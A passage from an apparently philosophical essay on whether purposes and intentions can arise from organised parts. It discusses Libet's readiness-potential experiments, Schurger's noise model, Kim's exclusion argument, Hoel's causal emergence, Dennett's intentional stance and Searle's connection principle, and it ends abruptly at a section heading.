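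In *Emotion is Essential to All Intentional Behaviors*, Freeman (2000) applied the idea to action. He thought actions begin in the limbic system, a group of connected brain structures involved in memory and emotion. One of them, the entorhinal cortex, receives signals from all the senses and exchanges them with the hippocampus, which helps an animal find its way and keep track of the order of events. The entorhinal cortex then sends signals back to all the sensory areas. Freeman believed that this loop changes its pattern of activity three to seven times a second, and that the patterns include possible future states, such as having found food.

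When such a pattern forms in a hungry animal, the limbic system sends the muscles a command to search and prepares the sensory areas for what the animal may find. The animal sniffs, the result changes the pattern, and another search begins. In humans, the frontal lobes predict the future in more detail, but on Freeman's account they neither start the action nor set its aim.

The preparation of the sensory areas matters because it might supply a standard of success. In *Nonlinear Brain Dynamics and Intention According to Aquinas*, Freeman (2008) says that animals recognise success or failure by means of the sensations they have predicted. But a wrong prediction is not always a failure. A dentist's patient may expect pain and feel none without having failed at anything. A predicted state is a goal because the animal wants it, and Freeman assumes this when he describes the search as one for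 "desired future states". His account explains how a desire could direct a search better than it explains how a system comes to desire anything.

He also used "intention" more broadly than most philosophers do. He took the word from Thomas Aquinas, who used it to mean tending towards something, and applied it to animals as simple as salamanders. Like Frankfurt's spider, a salamander looking for food has a purpose but need not have made a commitment. According to *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality* (1999), intentional acts do not require awareness, while voluntary acts require self-awareness.

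The direct evidence covers only part of the theory. The rabbits were already thirsty, and the maps show how they recognised a smell that might signal water. Freeman extended this finding to intentions partly by analogy, because the limbic system has similar connections and produces similar waves. Nobody found a map that corresponded to an intention in these experiments.

### Libet's clock

In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet looked more directly for the beginning of an intention in people. He asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot of light circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

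A single recording is too noisy to show much, so Libet aligned about forty at the moment of movement and averaged them. The average showed the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in the 1960s. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (Liljenström, 2021) reports that this shift began about 550 milliseconds before movements that people said they had not planned, and about 1,050 milliseconds before those they had. People said they felt the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before moving. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

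Liljenström offers another explanation. The volunteers knew they would have to move fairly soon, so they may have been planning a little even when they said they weren't, and planning makes the potential start earlier. He is also unconvinced by a later study in which Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, up to ten seconds ahead, whether someone would press a button with the left or the right hand. The predictions were at most about 60 per cent accurate, when guessing would give 50. A slight leaning towards one hand could explain that result without any decision having been made.

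### How noise can look like a decision

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the start of the readiness potential marks an event at all. In their model, a quantity x stands for activity in the brain's movement areas, and the person moves when x reaches a threshold. In each small step of time Δt, x changes by

δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The drift I pushes x upward at a constant rate. The leak k pulls x back, more strongly the higher x is. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number drawn at each step and c sets the size of the fluctuations.

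*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, which uses a modified version of the model, describes I as the general imperative to respond. In Libet's task, this imperative comes from the person's agreement to move at some point. Suppose I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. Drift and leak then balance at I/k = 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.3 the person would never move without noise. If c is 0.1, the noise makes x vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. If x kept varying after it reached the threshold, it would be above the threshold about 16 per cent of the time. With no imperative, x would vary around 0 and be above the threshold only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The agreement to move makes a movement likely, and the noise determines when it happens.

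A coin can show why the average looks like a decision building up. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until heads are three ahead of tails. One toss before the end, heads must have been two ahead. Two tosses before the end, they must have been one ahead, because a lead of three would already have stopped the game. If many games are lined up at their last toss and the lead is averaged at each step, the average therefore climbs steadily towards the end, even though the coin is fair.

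In Schurger's model the climb takes longer, because the leak only gradually erases the effect of each fluctuation. If x runs freely and happens to be at the threshold θ at some moment, its average value t seconds earlier is

I/k + (θ − I/k)e^(−kt)

With the numbers above, this gives about 0.24 two seconds before, 0.26 one second before and 0.3 at the threshold. Counting only the first time x reaches the threshold makes the curve lower and its final rise steeper. The curve resembles the readiness potential when turned upside down, since the voltage is negative. In this model, nothing in particular happens two seconds before the movement. The decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, which comes much later than the event Libet thought he had found.

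The model closely resembles the landscapes that describe finger movements. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* points out that x moves like a ball that noise pushes around in a single valley. The paper's own model has two valleys, one for rest and one for movement, and the hilltop between them acts as the threshold. As in Kelso's finger model, though, the purpose comes from outside the equations, here through I.

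### Testing the model

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene tested the model by occasionally interrupting their volunteers with a sound, which was the signal to press the button as fast as possible. The sounds came at random, so the volunteers could not prepare for them. But if x is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the sound arrives, and the response should then be quick. The model therefore predicts that a slow negative shift will come before the sound on trials with fast responses. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the experiment confirmed this. This result is good evidence that a gradual build-up can occur without a decision to move at that moment.

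It is weaker evidence for this particular model. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) challenged the case for the model in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, and other models can produce the same average curve and the same spread of waiting times. In one, activity rises in a straight line whose slope varies from trial to trial. Another, in *Self-Organized Criticality Explains Readiness Potential* (2022), compares the brain to a sandpile in which one extra grain may cause an avalanche of any size. A readiness potential appears when the largest avalanches cross a threshold, and it again has no definite starting point. Schurger (2018) revised his own model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, because the original noise term assumes that noise is independent from one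 moment to the next, and real neural noise is not.

None of the models requires a single early event to start the build-up. Brain scans also suggest that the build-up has no single location. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity grows in sensory and association areas, as well as motor ones, for several seconds before a movement.

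Newer experiments test what people know about the build-up while it is happening. Earlier researchers had interrupted volunteers and asked whether they were already preparing to move. Those who said yes tended to show a readiness potential just before the interruption, so the potential seemed to reflect a conscious intention. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that some of these people had been about to move and could no longer stop.

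Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked, but to hold back if they heard a tone. Anyone who pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone evidently could no longer stop, so the researchers grouped those trials separately. Only that group showed the build-up in brain activity before the tone. In the remaining trials, among the 20 students with usable recordings, brain activity looked much the same whether or not people said they had been preparing to press. When the researchers added back the trials in which people had failed to stop, the difference reported earlier reappeared.

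This makes it unlikely that the early part of the readiness potential is a conscious intention. People may still have access to the build-up, since the model that best fitted their answers was one in which they consult the current level of x when asked. People also reported preparing in fairly few trials, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Their reports did go with a weakening of the beta rhythm over the motor cortex shortly before the tone, which may be a better sign of preparation.

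Another recent result is harder to explain as pure noise. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace in three conditions that differed in how predictable the sensory result was. They concluded that the readiness potential reflects what a person expects the press to bring about. An accumulator model could account for this if the expectation changed the drift or the threshold, but the build-up would then carry some information about the action's outcome and not be purely random.

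Reports of the urge itself can also vary. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* links both preparation and awareness to where in time people direct their attention. If attention can shift the moment people feel an urge, we can learn little about which came first by comparing that moment with the start of the readiness potential.

### Stimulating the brain

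Surgeons sometimes operate on patients who are awake, and stimulate the surface of the brain to find areas they must not damage. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues tested seven patients during such operations. In three, they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and the patients felt a strong desire to move. Depending on the site, they wanted to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity.

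In the other four patients, the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, which is nearer the front of the brain. These patients moved their limbs or mouths but firmly denied it.

The experiment is valuable because it changes brain activity instead of only recording it. It shows that the feeling of wanting to move and the movement can occur separately. It does not show that intentions are made in the parietal cortex, because there were only seven patients, all with brain conditions that required surgery, and current applied at one point can affect distant areas. Itzhak Fried and colleagues had already produced urges to move by stimulating the supplementary motor area, in the frontal lobe. If stimulating several places can produce the same feeling, each may trigger a wider pattern of activity, as a few receptors do in Freeman's rabbits.

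An urge also falls short of an intention. Someone who suddenly wants to lick their lips during an operation has not committed to doing it, and may well decide not to.

### Moving now and moving next year

Suppose a woman decides in October to visit her brother in Lisbon in May. According to Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), such a decision settles the matter, so she doesn't have to keep asking herself whether to go. It also rules out conflicting plans, such as a course that meets every day in May, and gives her new things to work out, such as how to get there. She may do nothing about the trip for months and still intend to go.

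The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) connects such plans with movements. The plan to visit Lisbon is a distal intention. On the day, the woman has to form a proximal intention to leave for the airport now, which fits the plan to her situation. As she picks up her suitcase, motor intentions adjust her grip to the handle, usually without her noticing. A proximal intention need not come from a distal one, since people often act without planning ahead.

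Libet's task measures only the last part of this sequence. *The performance of mind* points out that the volunteers had consciously decided to move a finger before the readiness potential began. They had left only the exact moment open, and noise is most likely to determine the timing when, as here, people have no reason to choose one moment over another. A woman whose flight leaves at ten does have a reason to leave home by a certain time, so she doesn't need a random fluctuation to prompt her.

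*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), by Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik, supports this distinction. It reports an experiment in which people chose between two charities. On some trials their choice could decide which charity received a large donation, and on others both would receive the same amount regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was largely absent before those that did. The accumulator model may therefore explain arbitrary movements but not most of the decisions that matter.

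Between October and May the woman sleeps, works and thinks about other things, so her plan must survive as a lasting change in her brain, probably in the strength of connections between neurons, rather than as continuous activity. In Freeman's terms, it would resemble the assembly for a smell the rabbit is not currently smelling. The pattern is absent, but the right cue can bring it back. An advertisement for flights might recall the plan, just as the sight of a hole recalls the digging procedure in Atlan's model. But she would also remember the plan if she had given it up, so her memory must also preserve the fact that she is still committed to going. None of these experiments shows how a brain does that.

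Language lets her commit to doing something in the second week of May, a time that no sight or smell in October picks out. Putting a plan into words may also make people more likely to carry it out. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial in which a company told its employees when they could get a free flu vaccination. About 33 per cent of those who received only this information got vaccinated. The figure was about 4 percentage points higher among employees whose letter also asked them to write down a date and time. Asking for a date alone made no reliable difference. The effect is modest, but it came from writing a few words that settled when to act, a choice Libet left open to his volunteers.

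Other people also help to keep plans going. The brother in Lisbon may ask when she is arriving, and her promise to come gives her a reason to go even if she no longer feels like it. Freeman thought that shared rituals and contact with others also shape the brain's patterns of activity, a view Kozma and Noack (2017) discuss in their review of his work.

The same influences were present in Libet's laboratory, although his equipment did not record them. Someone explained the task, and the volunteers understood it, agreed to it and remembered it for the whole session. The content of their intention came from that conversation, but the intention was still their own, as the violinist's wish to play well is her own, and they could have left.

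## Whether the purpose of a whole does any causal work

If asked why her wrist moved, one of Libet's volunteers would probably have said that she had agreed to move it. A physiologist could trace the movement back from the muscle through the spinal cord to the motor cortex without mentioning the agreement. If the cells account for the movement, it is unclear what the intention adds, or whether something made only of cells can have purposes.

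### What a whole can have that its parts lack

We can't conclude that a person lacks purposes just because none of their cells has them. That would be a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A series of notes can be a melody even though no single note is one. Inferring from parts to whole is sometimes right, since a machine contains no gold if none of its parts does, but it fails for properties that depend on how the parts are arranged, such as being a melody.

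Exposing the fallacy removes an objection to step 4, the claim that purposes can arise from the organisation of parts that lack them, but gives no reason to believe it. Someone who thought sand dunes have purposes could also say it doesn't matter that the grains have none. We can explain what arrangement contributes to a melody, because the order and timing of the notes produce its intervals and rhythm. To explain a purpose, we have to show how an arrangement of cells gives activity a standard of success, which theories of self-maintenance and natural selection attempt to do.

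A property is emergent if a whole has it and its parts lack it, but philosophers use this word for two very different situations. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes harder, and a jam forms. The jam travels backwards along the road, although every car in it is moving forwards or standing still. This is weak emergence, because anyone who knew how each driver reacts to the car in front could in principle work out how the jam would behave.

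A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew everything about atoms. The archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and how it would affect the nerves of the nose, but not, Broad thought, what ammonia smells like. Broad also thought the chemical properties of compounds might be strongly emergent, but physicists have since explained chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. Smell is harder to explain because it involves conscious experience, and philosophers still disagree about it.

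If intentions were strongly emergent, a decision to lift a hand might move the hand in a way that the physics of the body did not account for. *Downward Causation* (2011), an essay on a physics blog, questions whether such independence from the lower levels has a clear meaning. Strong emergence would also undermine step 3, that a person consists only of cells and their organisation, because extra laws would be at work. An engineer who copied the organisation could not be sure that those laws would apply to the copy. Weak emergence therefore suits the seven-step argument better, but if the behaviour of the parts already determines what the body does, the purpose may have no effect.

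### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher at Brown University, developed this worry into an argument in the 1990s. Here is how it applies to someone reaching for a glass of water.

1. The intention to drink is not identical to any activity in the brain.
2. The intention nevertheless depends on brain activity, so it could not have been different without some physical difference.
3. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The arm's movement therefore has one, in the activity of the brain.
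4. An event with one sufficient cause has no other, separate cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, like a death from two bullets that reach the heart together.
5. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in this way.
6. So the intention does not cause the arm to move.

Because of premise 2, the same reasoning applies even if the intention causes only other mental states, such as the satisfaction of having drunk. That satisfaction also depends on brain activity, which has its own physical cause.

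Kim thought the argument gave us a reason to reject premise 1, rather than to conclude that intentions do nothing. If the intention is the brain activity, it causes whatever the brain activity causes. This need not rule out intentions in machines, which have no neurons, because Kim allowed that a mental state defined by what it does could have a different physical basis in each kind of creature. An intention might be neural activity in a person and electrical activity in a machine.

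Onnis, in *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, discusses Jessica Wilson's view that there are only two ways to defend emergent causes. One is to deny that physical events always have sufficient physical causes, which leads to strong emergence. The other is to deny that a sufficient physical cause rules out other causes, which leads to weak emergence. The second is more attractive, partly because Kim's reasoning would otherwise apply far beyond minds. For example, the molecules in a hurricane are sufficient to tear off a roof, but it would be odd to conclude that the hurricane didn't tear it off.

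### Which cause makes the difference

The philosopher Christian List, partly in work with Peter Menzies, argues that a cause is what makes a difference to its effect. The effect happens if the cause does, and would not have happened without it. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of water while a million neurons fire in a particular pattern. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the pattern would have been different, but the person would still have wanted the water and reached for it. So the intention made the difference, not the exact pattern, because without the intention the person would have left the glass alone.

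Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives the similar example of a thermostat in a room. The positions and speeds of all the air molecules are enough to predict that it will read 20 degrees. But countless other arrangements of molecules would have given the same reading, whereas a different temperature would have changed it. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, likewise argues that behaviour depends mainly on what is meaningful to a living system, and not on the physical details that carry the meaning at a given moment.

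This account also fits Schurger's model of Libet's task. A volunteer's agreement to move makes the difference to whether they move, and the noise makes the difference to when.

Kim could reply that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect. A gardener's failure to water the plants makes a difference to whether they die, but it exerts no force on them. The distinction is fair, and List's account does not show that an intention adds any force to those the neurons exert. But step 4 requires only that the person has a purpose, and on List's account that purpose can also explain what the person does.

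### Organisation as a constraint

In *Dynamics in Action* (1999), the philosopher Alicia Juarrero argues that not all causes are pushes, because an organised whole can constrain its parts by making some of their possible behaviours more likely than others. For example, a "q" in English spelling makes "u" very likely to come next without exerting any force on it. She argues that an intention reorganises the brain's activity so that some movements become much more likely and others almost impossible. The intention term in the model of finger movements is a constraint of this kind.

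Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, object that the constraints alone then cause the behaviour. They borrow an example in which Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If certain constraints in Sid's brain are enough to organise his climbing, it seems to make no difference that they are directed at reaching the top, because they would have moved his legs in the same way if they had been directed at nothing.

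Autonomy theorists might answer that some constraints exist only because of what they help to maintain. This explains why the constraint exists, but not what its having a purpose contributes to the climb. A better answer is that the constraint, together with Sid's other habits and needs, is his wish to reach the top. The purpose is then not a separate cause that the constraint could make redundant. But this answer is close to Kim's own, because it gives the purpose a causal role by identifying it with something physical.

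### Hoel's measure on four states

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show mathematically that the large-scale states of a system can be stronger causes than its small-scale ones. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called effective information. If an experimenter puts a system into a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, the effective information is how much, on average, the experimenter can learn about the next state from knowing the starting one. It is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

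One of Hoel's examples has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses the starting state at random, each of the four has a probability of 1/4 of coming next. Knowing that the system started in state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing that it started in state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each of those states only from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The average is

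(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we group states 1 to 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The starting state determines the next one, so if the experimenter chooses between A and B with equal probability, the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase in effective information under a less detailed description causal emergence.

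He compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. A sender could try to send two bits at a time by setting the system to one of its four states, but the receiver could not tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. With A and B, the sender sends only one bit at a time but makes no errors. If an intention groups many patterns of neural activity as A groups three states, it might be a better cause than any of the patterns. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), the information theorist Simon DeDeo says that a description more detailed than one in terms of beliefs and desires would miss the real causes.

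The effect can occur without randomness. In a noiseless network of six logic gates, grouping raises the effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits, because several starting states lead to the same next state. But there can be no gain if every small-scale state leads to a different next state. Hoel leaves open whether the lowest level of physics is like that.

### How to weight the interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the gain comes from changing the experiment halfway through. He calls it "a normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In the four-state example, an experimenter who chooses equally among the four states starts in state 4 a quarter of the time, while one who chooses equally between A and B starts there half the time. The table shows the information in bits when both descriptions use the same weights.

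| Chance of starting in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping states adds no information in either row. Hoel's comparison takes the 0.81 from the first row and the 1 from the second. Aaronson points out that the full description can never carry less information than the grouped one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to. He accepts that he scratched his nose because it itched, and denies only that this is a problem for the view that physics fixes what his nose does.

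In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that matching the weights would have absurd results. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down" and weight the two positions accordingly. He is right that nobody does this. In a medical trial, for example, researchers may give half the patients a drug without asking how many molecular states count as taking it. This shows that equal weights are convenient at each scale, but the table still suggests that the extra information comes from the experimenter's choice. Hoel (2016) also suggests that the weights might come from nature. The advantage of the larger scale would then depend on how often the surroundings put a system into each of its states, which researchers would have to measure.

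Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, adds that nobody can change the large-scale state of a system without also changing its small-scale state. For example, an experimenter who switches the system from B to A must put it into small-scale state 1, 2 or 3. Dewhurst concludes that Hoel has found a useful form of weak emergence, in which a less detailed description gives better predictions, but that nothing in the system has gained causal power.

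Hoel and others have since revised the theory. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports the gain with many other measures of causation. The exception was effective information itself when the researchers weighted states by how often they actually occur.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* replaces effective information with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. Determinism is how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and specificity is how much the effects of different states differ. Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1. With equal weights, the four-state system has a specificity of 1 and a determinism of about 0.41, so it scores 0.41. The grouped system scores 1. Hoel now credits each scale with what it adds, here 0.41 for the four states and 0.59 for the grouping, and no longer says that the larger scale replaces the smaller one.

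He also says that the new theory finds gains when the weights match. That is true of the four-state system, where grouping raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81 with the weights in the first row of the table, and from 0.5 to 1 with those in the second. But in each row, grouping leaves the number of bits unchanged. The score rises because it divides the information by the most that a system of that size could carry, which is two bits for four states and one bit for two. The score is a good measure of how efficient a description is, but it is less clear that it measures how much a cause can do.

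Grouping too much is also a risk. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who study causal inference, give the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that affect the heart differently. Changing someone's total could help or harm, depending on which kind changes. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the theory guard against this by also requiring the large-scale state to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the 2025 theory from a single sequence of groupings to all the scales of a system.

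None of these changes would make the four-state system purposeful, because its state A is no more directed at an end than the "up" position of a light switch. If Hoel is right, the states of a whole can be causes, but we would need a separate argument to show that some of them are purposes.

### The intentional stance

Dewhurst thinks Hoel's results fit best with Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", a regularity that an observer can use to predict what a complicated system will do without tracking every detail. Dennett treats purposes as patterns of this kind, so on his view it is a mistake to look for an extra cause inside the person.

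Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the program will work as its designers intended. Most opponents take the intentional stance, and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. This usually works even for a player who knows nothing about circuits or programs. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, for people and machines alike.

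Dennett argues that purposes are more than an observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of subatomic particles, including where the stock market will close days later. He argues that if they never thought of anyone as wanting to buy or sell, they would miss a pattern that is really there. For instance, they would not see that the same purchase could have been made by telephone or by letter, with quite different particles moving.

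Critics object that predicting is itself purposeful. If a thing has purposes only because somebody interprets it, the interpreter's own purposes need another interpreter, and so on without end. Dennett can avoid this by saying that the pattern is there whether or not anyone uses it. But then the purpose doesn't come from an interpreter, and it is misleading to call it a mere way of talking.

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived purposes. In his view, natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines, so if having a designer makes a machine's purposes derived, ours are derived too. On his account, we can't distinguish the two kinds of purpose by how well they predict behaviour, because a chess computer and its human opponent can be equally predictable as players who want to win.

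Some differences remain. When someone turns the dial on a thermostat, the thermostat pursues the new temperature and does nothing to restore the old one. The woman whose father pushed her into playing the violin may keep practising after he has lost interest, and may resist if he tells her to stop. An observer who takes the intentional stance can see this difference, because it affects what each will do next. The distinction is then a matter of how far a goal persists without the person or process that supplied it. On this reading, step 1 is true of people, but "purposes of their own" means something that a machine could have to a greater or lesser extent.

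### Physical conditions for an intentional system

A lecturer who treats the lectern as wanting to stay where it is will never be wrong, but will predict only what was already obvious. Taking this example from Dennett, beim Graben asks what physical features a system needs for the intentional stance to be worthwhile. He arrives at a series of conditions, each narrower than the last.

The system must be out of equilibrium, because a system in equilibrium, like the lectern, has little behaviour to predict. It must be nonlinear, meaning that its responses are not proportional to what acts on it, because only nonlinear systems can organise themselves into distinct patterns like the magnetic snakes. It must use up energy to keep its pattern going. It must also behave rationally, by which beim Graben means that it reduces a difference imposed from outside in the most efficient way available. The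 convection rolls in a heated pan of oil meet this condition.

These conditions explain why the intentional stance is useless for a lectern, but they don't establish what would count as failure. If the oil always takes the most efficient path, it never makes a mistake. The condition of rationality also fits living things badly. Froese and colleagues point out that an organism that always used up its energy as fast as possible would soon die. They also cite counterexamples to the general principle that systems favour the states that use up energy fastest.

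Beim Graben adds a stricter condition for "true believers", the systems that really have beliefs and desires. The intentional stance must still work when the observer and the observed change places. A true believer must therefore be able to use beliefs and desires to explain both its own behaviour and that of its interpreters. Adults talking to one another can do this, but the condition excludes the baby under the mobile because it has no theory about what the psychologist wants. A program that could predict its users' behaviour by attributing beliefs to them might come closer to qualifying than a hungry spider. The condition seems to pick out a social skill that many creatures with purposes lack.

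### Meaning as a source of unpredictability

Froese and colleagues want purposes to have an effect that physics alone does not determine. They propose a test, the Participation Criterion, under which measurement must in principle be able to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. The measured difference must also be one that physiologists cannot already explain in their own terms.

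Froese and colleagues apply the test to the autogen, a model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon of how chemistry might have begun to have purposes. Some molecules speed up one another's formation, and a by-product assembles into a shell around them. The shell stops the reaction before it uses up its materials, and if the shell breaks, the reaction can start again and build another. Deacon regards this tendency to preserve the whole as purposeful. They reply that the chemistry fully determines what happens, so the autogen would behave the same way if it had no purpose.

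Their alternative, irruption theory, assumes that an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, that no measurement can show how, and that the body's physical state does not completely fix what the agent does. They argue that a purpose should therefore show up as bodily activity that physiology cannot fully predict. Researchers could look for a rise in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, when someone is striving for something. To allow for this unpredictability, they appeal to interpretations of quantum mechanics on which the result of a measurement is not fixed in advance, and suggest that the body may amplify such small uncertainties.

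The theory would answer Kim's argument by denying that the movement has a sufficient physical cause. It would also contradict step 3, since a person would have something besides organised cells. The extra variability when people held a pattern at high speed in the finger experiments fits the theory's prediction. But slips and corrections could explain it, and Froese and colleagues need, as evidence, a rise in uncertainty that has no physiological explanation. Even if researchers found such a rise, it would be hard to show that a purpose caused it, because the theory says that its source cannot be measured.

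Unpredictability also has no direction. If noise disturbs Sid's brain, something must still turn the disturbance into a step uphill rather than a fall. Froese and colleagues say that the body is organised to respond to such disturbances in a way that suits its ends, through constraints that have formed inside and around it. But they objected to other theories on the grounds that such constraints leave the end itself with no causal role, and the same objection applies to their own theory.

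The Participation Criterion is easier to meet without its extra demand. If the glass is empty, a person who wants water will try the tap and a person who doesn't will stop, so an observer can measure the difference that the purpose makes. Froese and colleagues would not count this difference as meeting the criterion if physiologists could explain why the person tries the tap. They would be right only if a purpose must be something beyond the physiology, the premise that Kim advised giving up.

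## Whether having a purpose requires a personal perspective

An observer who sees someone find the glass empty and try the tap has good evidence of a purpose, but has not observed the person's thirst. Step 6 of the argument is that the organisation behind such behaviour does not require a personal perspective. A perspective may mean conscious experience, things mattering to the system, or self-representation, and the question of whether a purpose requires one has a different answer for each.

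### Experience as the source of aboutness

Some philosophers think that a mind without conscious experience could not have mental states about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of this idea. On the weak version, some states with intentionality consist of experience, while on the strong version all of them do. On the moderate version, which most defenders prefer, every such state either consists of experience or gets its content at least partly from states that do.

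In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued roughly as follows.

1. What a perceptual experience is about cannot be separated from how it feels. Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to an object in a particular place.
2. What a conscious thought or desire is about cannot be separated from how it feels either. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and Horgan and Tienson think readers can feel the difference between the two.
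3. So two creatures whose experiences have been exactly alike all their lives will share many beliefs about what they perceive.
4. These beliefs, together with the way more abstract thoughts feel, ensure that the two creatures also share many other beliefs and desires.

Premise 2 is controversial. The philosopher Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first time he had images of a speech on television, and the second time he noticed nothing related to Bush. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that experience is enough for intentionality, not that intentionality requires it.

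Uriah Kriegel and others argue that experience is necessary because nothing else could determine exactly what a thought is about. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to find a physical fact that makes a thought about the rabbit rather than about its parts. They say the two thoughts feel different, and that this difference determines which one a person is having. Their argument works only if all the physical facts together leave open which thought it is, and anyone who thinks the mind is physical has reason to deny that.

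Defenders of the view also disagree about unconscious states. For Kriegel, an unconscious state is about something if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would say so. The interpreter need not exist, but its interpretations would be conscious. Angela Mendelovici takes the stronger position that unconscious states are not strictly about anything, although psychologists may find it useful to treat them as if they were. On her view, the woman who decides in October to visit her brother in Lisbon has no state that is strictly about Lisbon while she is in dreamless sleep, only a disposition to have such thoughts when awake. This fits badly with Bratman's idea that an intention stays in force between the decision and the action, unless the disposition is enough to keep it in force. In that case, the disagreement is partly about words.

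Even the moderate version would not refute step 6 by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as covering only the intentional states that actually exist, which leaves open that other kinds are possible. The moderate version also applies more directly to intentions than to purposes, since a heart has a purpose without being about anything.

### Searle's connection principle

In 1990 John Searle defended a more specific claim, which he called the connection principle. A simplified version of his argument has two premises.

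1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspects and not others. A thirsty person who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, can do this, because facts about neurons or behaviour never settle which aspect is involved.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

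The conclusion follows from the premises, so most objections concern premise 2. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle supports it only by saying that he can't think of an alternative. They say he hasn't explained why consciousness should be needed rather than a certain humidity or time of day.

Fodor and Lepore also find it hard to say what it means for an unconscious state to be capable of becoming conscious. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue can guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance, so the word is already influencing what they say. Once they remember it, it has very different effects. Fodor and Lepore suggest that remembering may therefore produce a new mental state. If so, the earlier state was about a word but could never have been conscious. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection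 principle*, raises a simpler problem. If being conscious is what preserves a state's aspect, merely being able to become conscious should not have the same effect.

Another difficulty comes from people whose behaviour conflicts with what they think. A manager may sincerely judge that women are as capable as men whenever the question comes up, yet keep promoting less qualified men. We would naturally say he unconsciously believes that women are less capable, but he isn't disposed to think so consciously.

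Differences of aspect can also affect what a machine does. If a clinic's database has separate entries for a patient's maiden and married names, the program may send a reminder for one and not the other. Searle would answer that the entries refer to a patient only because the staff read them that way. But then premise 2 depends on the distinction between original and derived intentionality, which the point about aspects does not establish.

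### Pursuing a goal without noticing

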